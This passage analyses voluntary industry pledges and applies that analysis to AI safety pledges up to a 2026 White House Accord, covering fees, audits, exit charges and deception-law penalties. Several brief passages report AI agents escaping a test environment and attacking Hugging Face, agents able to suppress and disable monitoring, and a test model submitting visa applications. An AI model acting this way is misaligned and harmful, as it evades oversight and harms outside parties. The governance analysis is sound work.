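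A company that left Responsible Care also had to leave its trade association and lose the association's lobbying and other services. Some companies may have put up with audits they disliked to keep those services. *Voluntary Codes* notes that chemical associations in many countries don't require their members to adopt Responsible Care. Comparing those countries with the United States might help separate this motive from others, although their laws and industries differ too.

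Successful schemes also tend to combine audits with outside pressure, so it is hard to tell which of the two keeps firms in. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and also need clear, impartial evaluation.

An experimenter could separate these influences by paying for audits in some industries or regions and not in others. Refunding the audit fee to randomly chosen firms within one pledge wouldn't be enough, because in the model the fee increases membership by changing how many firms the whole group needs. The experiment might be possible with small factories in many towns, but there are too few leading AI developers to divide into groups.

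### What a designer can copy

The calculations below use the ten-firm example with an enforcement strength of 2. Like the earlier extensions, they apply McEvoy and Stranlund's formulas to cases their papers don't cover.

The Accord scaled its fees to size, charging brands according to how much they bought from Bangladesh. In the earlier version of the model with nine small firms and one leading firm, the leading firm carries out 5.5 of the ten units of risky activity. The audits cost 1.5 in total if all ten firms sign.

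| | Each small firm | Leading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the tax | 0.128 | 1.403 |
| Loss under the pledge with equal fees | 0.173 | 0.398 |
| Loss under the pledge with fees in proportion to size | 0.098 | 1.073 |

Every firm prefers the pledge if fees are proportional, but the small firms would rather pay the tax if fees are equal. The Accord also capped its fees, which makes a scheme more attractive to its largest members, but in this example the small firms will refuse to sign unless the leading firm pays at least 37 per cent of the bill.

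If the leading firm paid in full proportion to its size, it would provide 55 per cent of the enforcer's income. Regulators of auditors often worry when a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent. The enforcer could collect the leading firm's fees several years in advance, so that the firm couldn't threaten to withhold them after a bad report.

The fee should depend on something easy to verify, such as revenue. If it depended on how much risky activity a developer reported, the developer would have another reason to under-report.

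**A minimum membership.** The 2012 agreement in Bangladesh would take effect only once four brands had joined, which protected PVH and Tchibo from having to pay for a scheme that hardly anyone else had joined. In laboratory experiments, agreements that required everyone to join formed more often than those that required only six of ten. But a minimum can also delay useful work. PVH and Tchibo were willing to pay for inspections in 2012, yet none were funded under the agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed, because it was still short of four brands. A designer could let willing firms begin with a smaller scheme while they wait for others.

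The minimum level of participation should usually be set as a share of the risky activity. In the 33/50 programme, 13 per cent of the companies produced most of the pollution, so a minimum based on the number of companies could have been met without covering most of the pollution.

**Benefits reserved for members.** The distributors got one audit instead of many, and members of the 33/50 programme seem to have had fewer inspections. A government could offer AI developers something similar by accepting the pledge's audit in place of its own. This is safe only if the pledge's audit is at least as good as the government's, because otherwise the most careless developers would have the strongest reason to join.

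In the ten-firm example, a small benefit reduces membership. If belonging is worth 0.1 to each signatory, the pledge needs only seven firms instead of nine, because each is willing to bear more of the cost. If it is worth 0.2, a pledge of all ten becomes stable, because each signatory loses 0.195 by staying, slightly less than the benefit. But a group of six would also be stable, since a seventh firm would have no reason to join. To get all ten, the designer would need to combine the benefit with a minimum membership of ten.

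**A cost of leaving.** Brands that signed the Accord committed for five years under a contract that unions could enforce. In the ten-firm example without member benefits, a firm that left a pledge of ten would save 0.195, or $19.5 million, in each remaining period if the other nine carried on. An exit charge larger than its total saving would keep it in. A departing firm is unlikely to pay voluntarily, so the pledge would need to collect the money in advance or have a contract that a court would enforce.

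The charge should not apply if so many firms leave that the pledge ends, because the remaining signatories must be free to abandon it. A fixed term also limits what a firm risks by signing. When the first Accord expired in 2018, most of its brands signed its successor.

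## Judging the AI pledges signed so far

AI developers can leave any pledge they had signed by December 2026 without paying an exit charge, and none of these pledges needed a minimum number of signatories to take effect. The table compares the four main pledges on the other points a designer should check.

| Pledge | Fallback | Restraint required | Who pays for checks | Penalty for a breach | Who stayed out |
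|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None that signing could avert | Testing, security and reporting, loosely defined | No checks on compliance | None | xAI, among others |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | A safety framework with limits the company sets itself | No checks on compliance | None | Most Chinese developers |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The same legal duties, met in another way | Detailed risk management for the most capable models | Normally the company | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Meta, and xAI in part |
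| White House Accord, 2026 | None announced | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Normally the company | None | Microsoft and Amazon, among others |

### The White House commitments of 2023

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 could not avert regulation by keeping their promises. When it announced the pledges, the White House said it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the companies intended to follow the commitments only until regulations covering the same subjects took effect.

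The commitments also required little of many signatories. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it didn't apply to a company that never overtook the leaders. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most powerful model. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and whether it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately answered each of the 480 questions and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

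| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Other companies | 10 | 41% |

The average for all 16 was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 per cent. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent, but half of them made no such models and mostly got the points automatically. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. On protecting model weights they averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (Another passage in the study gives 23 per cent for model weights, but the scores of the individual companies imply 17.)

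A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures private. A high score may also reflect things a company would have done without the pledge. For example, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which their customers would have wanted anyway.

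The gap between early and late signatories probably has more to do with the kind of company than with the date it signed. The first seven signatories included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, below the average for companies that signed in September.

Sixteen companies signed even though they faced no worse alternative if they refused, which suggests that the commitments required little of them beyond what they were already doing or planning to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define precisely what counts as keeping them and require evidence the public can check, such as a report after six months.

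### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish safety frameworks, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

This promise went further than the 2023 commitments, because it could require a company to stop. But each company set its own limit, and no enforcer could check whether a model had crossed it. A company could keep the promise by choosing a limit it didn't expect to reach. As in 2023, there was no fallback, audit fee or fine, so we can't use the number of signatories to test the theory.

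### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, which the EU's AI Act requires them to do. A developer that breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

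Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

The safety chapter requires independent outside evaluators to examine the most capable models. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because evaluators are scarce, companies may be able to use the second exception often.

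Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance some other way. This requirement resembles Dawson and Segerson's tax on firms that refuse to take part, which all ten firms in the example would sign to avoid. Meta presumably expected complying on its own terms to cost less than following the code.

Of the four pledges, the code comes closest to having a real fallback and a real penalty. But no signatory is pivotal, because if any one of them left, the code would survive and the others would face no new rule. So its long list of signatories is not evidence that audit fees raise membership.

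### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the Accord leaves open |
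|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How much risk should stop a release |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How far the team must be independent of the developers |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who qualifies, what they test and who sees the results |
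| Board committee | To receive the auditors' reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

Most of this concerns how a company supervises itself, and the Accord sets no limit on what it may build or release. The promise that models won't hack into other systems is much stricter. It amounts to a complete ban, and in McEvoy and Stranlund's model a self-financed pledge cannot sustain one.

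The companies largely wrote the terms themselves. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. The text had no timetable, but the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to one (CNA, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX attended in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
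|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim" for the board committee to meet and review compliance |

So an auditor hired in December will start work before the minimum standards are due. It could usefully look for gaps in a company's controls, but a favourable report at that stage would mean little. CNA's account of the meeting doesn't name any auditors.

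The Accord lacks the enforcer that the theory assumes. Each company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Nobody can fine a company that breaks its pledge, so no audit rate is high enough to deter cheating.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon may not be free riders

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the Accord, but neither company signed it, though both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Five of the 16 companies that made those commitments signed the Accord, and xAI was the only newcomer.

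In the theory, free riders gain when a pledge averts the fallback. The Accord doesn't avert one, so Microsoft and Amazon don't gain from it in that way. They might still benefit if the Accord makes the public trust AI companies more, much as Responsible Care seems to have protected the whole chemical industry after an accident.

Smaller developers may have had little chance to take part. The leading AI companies had met officials at the White House in August, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord is presented as representing every company that trains or deploys advanced models. Thousands of businesses deploy them.

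### Whether the government is threatening anything

When the White House unveiled the Accord, the vice president stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The president then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate policy.

The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to correct them. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days from that meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The companies' board reviews are due less than two weeks before then, so the task force could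 still recommend a fallback for companies that miss their deadlines.

It might instead hand more of the work to the industry. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). If that body collected fees and appointed the auditors, the Accord would have something like the common fund in the theory, but it would still need a penalty.

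Congress could threaten the signatories with a law such as the FRONTIER Act, which it is considering, but companies that already have to meet the pledge's principles would lose little more under it. Crowell & Moring say the bill includes many of the same principles, and the signatories accept in the Accord that it "may make sense" to turn their promises into law over time. They have also promised to carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them, so they haven't offered to comply in return for Congress holding off.

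State laws are another possible fallback, but the federal government is trying to remove them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expect the order to face legal obstacles that make its full effect uncertain.

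Developers benefit from these challenges whether or not they keep the Accord. A pledge would have more support if relief from state laws depended on it. For example, Congress could exempt companies from some state requirements only while they passed an independent audit, and restore the requirements for all companies if too few passed.

### Using deception law as the penalty

A company can break the law by making false statements about its safety measures, even if it was not required to adopt them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

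The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state is suing under a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

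The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes and make the company pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegations have not yet been proved.

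A signatory that lied about keeping the Accord could face a similar case. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, but had never given the auditor access to them, the state could sue over the false statement. It would not have to show that the Accord was binding.

The penalties might be large enough to deter cheating, depending on how a court counts violations. California's law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the largest fine in the pledge of nine firms, about $33 million, would take some 13,000 violations. A court could easily reach that number by counting each misled customer separately, but not by counting each public announcement.

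The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive practices anywhere in the United States, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can seek penalties only if the company breaches that order. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he will have to decide how strictly to treat companies whose cooperation the task force wants.

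This approach needs no new law, and the penalties could hurt a developer much more than expulsion from a pledge. But it works badly when promises are vague, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust" or that its board had not "aimed" to meet. Prosecutors also have to find out about the deception. California sued after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, but the Accord lets companies keep their audit reports private.

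Deception law also makes staying out of a pledge more attractive, because a company that makes no promise can't be sued for lying about one. It could therefore strengthen the penalty in a pledge that already had a fallback, but it could not replace the fallback.

A pledge's designer can make such lawsuits easier by requiring each signatory to publish a signed statement every year that names the auditor, describes what the auditor was allowed to see and lists any promises the company has not kept. It would be much easier to prove that this statement was false than to prove that a company had failed to be robust.

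### What supporters and critics make of the Accord

In a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step. He said controls and several layers of review should make people more confident that AI will work as intended. National Law Review adds that banks and other companies have long combined internal controls with independent testing and board oversight. A requirement to have working controls may also stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, and Congress could later make it compulsory.

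There is some sign that the Accord has influenced behaviour. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and the Californian lawsuit, and might have made the agreements anyway.

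Critics doubt that companies will police themselves strictly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The main objections in National Law Review are that a company faces no legal consequence for breaking its promises and that the Accord has no rules on the auditor's independence.

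*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes AI labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design among them. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. One of the tests is whether an independent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The Accord appears to fail this test, because the only body it requires to act on a bad audit is a committee of the company's own board.

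The Accord's early record gives the critics some support. In early October, within days of signing, OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Accord didn't specify what should happen next in either case. The companies might answer that such discoveries show the value of monitoring, and OpenAI did disclose its own problem.

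The Accord also exposes its signatories to antitrust risk because they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A stricter pledge that limited what each company may develop could attract more such suits unless Congress protected it.

The Accord doesn't satisfy the theory's conditions for a self-financed pledge. It has no fine and no fallback that depends on the signatories' conduct, and it would continue if any one company left. The six companies may still keep their promises because they fear an accident or care about their reputations. The theory leaves out these motives, so it can't be used to predict how long they will last.

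### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised on their own

OpenAI's agreements are more specific than anything in the Accord. Apollo Research will examine selected models, including unreleased ones, and judge whether they could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.

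The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, though it is closer to technical help than to an audit of whether OpenAI has kept a promise.

OpenAI also plans to embed evaluators in the company in the longer term, as Anthropic has done with METR. METR takes no money from AI companies, so donors pay for at least part of this work. If other signatories also rely on METR, they may pay for less of the Accord's auditing than the word "hire" suggests.

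Neither company's promise depends on what the other does. If Anthropic dismissed its evaluators, OpenAI would have no duty to respond, and no rule would take effect for either. Under the theory, the promises are therefore two separate acts of restraint rather than one pledge with two signatories.

Anthropic's policy on pausing does depend on its competitors. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it made an exception for when it lacks a significant lead over them. A company loses less by pausing when no rival is close behind, so Anthropic is more likely to keep the new promise than the old one.

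But this condition doesn't help rivals restrain each other. Two evenly matched developers that both had Anthropic's policy would carry on, because neither would have a lead. They could both stop if each had promised to pause when the other did. In Han and colleagues' model of a race, the promises that worked best were conditional in this second way.

A promise to match a rival's pause is useful only if each company can tell whether the other has stopped. An evaluator working inside both companies might be able to confirm this without revealing their secrets. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to do this, but neither company has asked it to.

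### Audits that the law requires

Illinois requires safety audits under SB 315. By October 2026 California had passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. These laws could supply some of what the Accord lacks, since a pledge could require its signatories to choose an auditor that California had approved.

A developer covered by an audit law can't opt out, although it can still lobby against the law, challenge it in court or try to stay outside its definitions. Any fee that New York charged developers under its RAISE Act, another state law on advanced AI, would also be compulsory. The fee could pay for enforcement, but it wouldn't be evidence of whether developers would join a pledge.

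California's SB-813, as Thomas describes it, is closer to a pledge, because each developer could choose whether to pay for a licensed verifier's checks in return for some protection from lawsuits.

Audit laws can also make a separate pledge cheaper to join. Suppose a law in the ten-firm example requires every firm to buy audits costing 0.15, and the pledge's enforcer can use the results. Signatories then pay only for the extra auditing the pledge needs. With six signatories, each would lose 0.125 through restraint and 0.10 in extra audit fees, for a total of 0.225. This is less than the 0.255 each would lose under the tax, so the pledge needs six signatories instead of nine.

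This arithmetic, which extends McEvoy and Stranlund's formulas, suggests that a future pledge may attract fewer members where audit laws are strong. That wouldn't be a failure, because companies outside the pledge would still be audited.

### Why the lists of signatories are poor evidence

The six companies signed the Accord in September, more than two months before they agreed on dates for hiring auditors, so their reason for joining can't have been that the audit bill made their membership necessary. All six were still involved in December, but most of the audit costs had not yet come due.

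The fee may also be too small to matter. At the rough estimate of $5 million a year for a resident team, it would not raise membership even in the ten-firm example, and it would be a negligible expense for companies as large as Google and Nvidia.

The number of signatories is equally weak evidence that audits put companies off. The 2023 commitments had 16 signatories and no audits, while the Accord has six signatories and does have audits. But the two pledges came from different governments, three years apart, and the White House decided whom to invite.

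The Accord's deadlines will provide somewhat better evidence, as on-site audits did for the chemical distributors. If all six AI companies have auditors with real access after January 2027, they will have shown that they accept audits at the present price. To learn whether the price itself leads companies to join, a government would have to threaten a costly rule, agree to drop it only if enough companies joined, and announce the audit fee before anyone signed.
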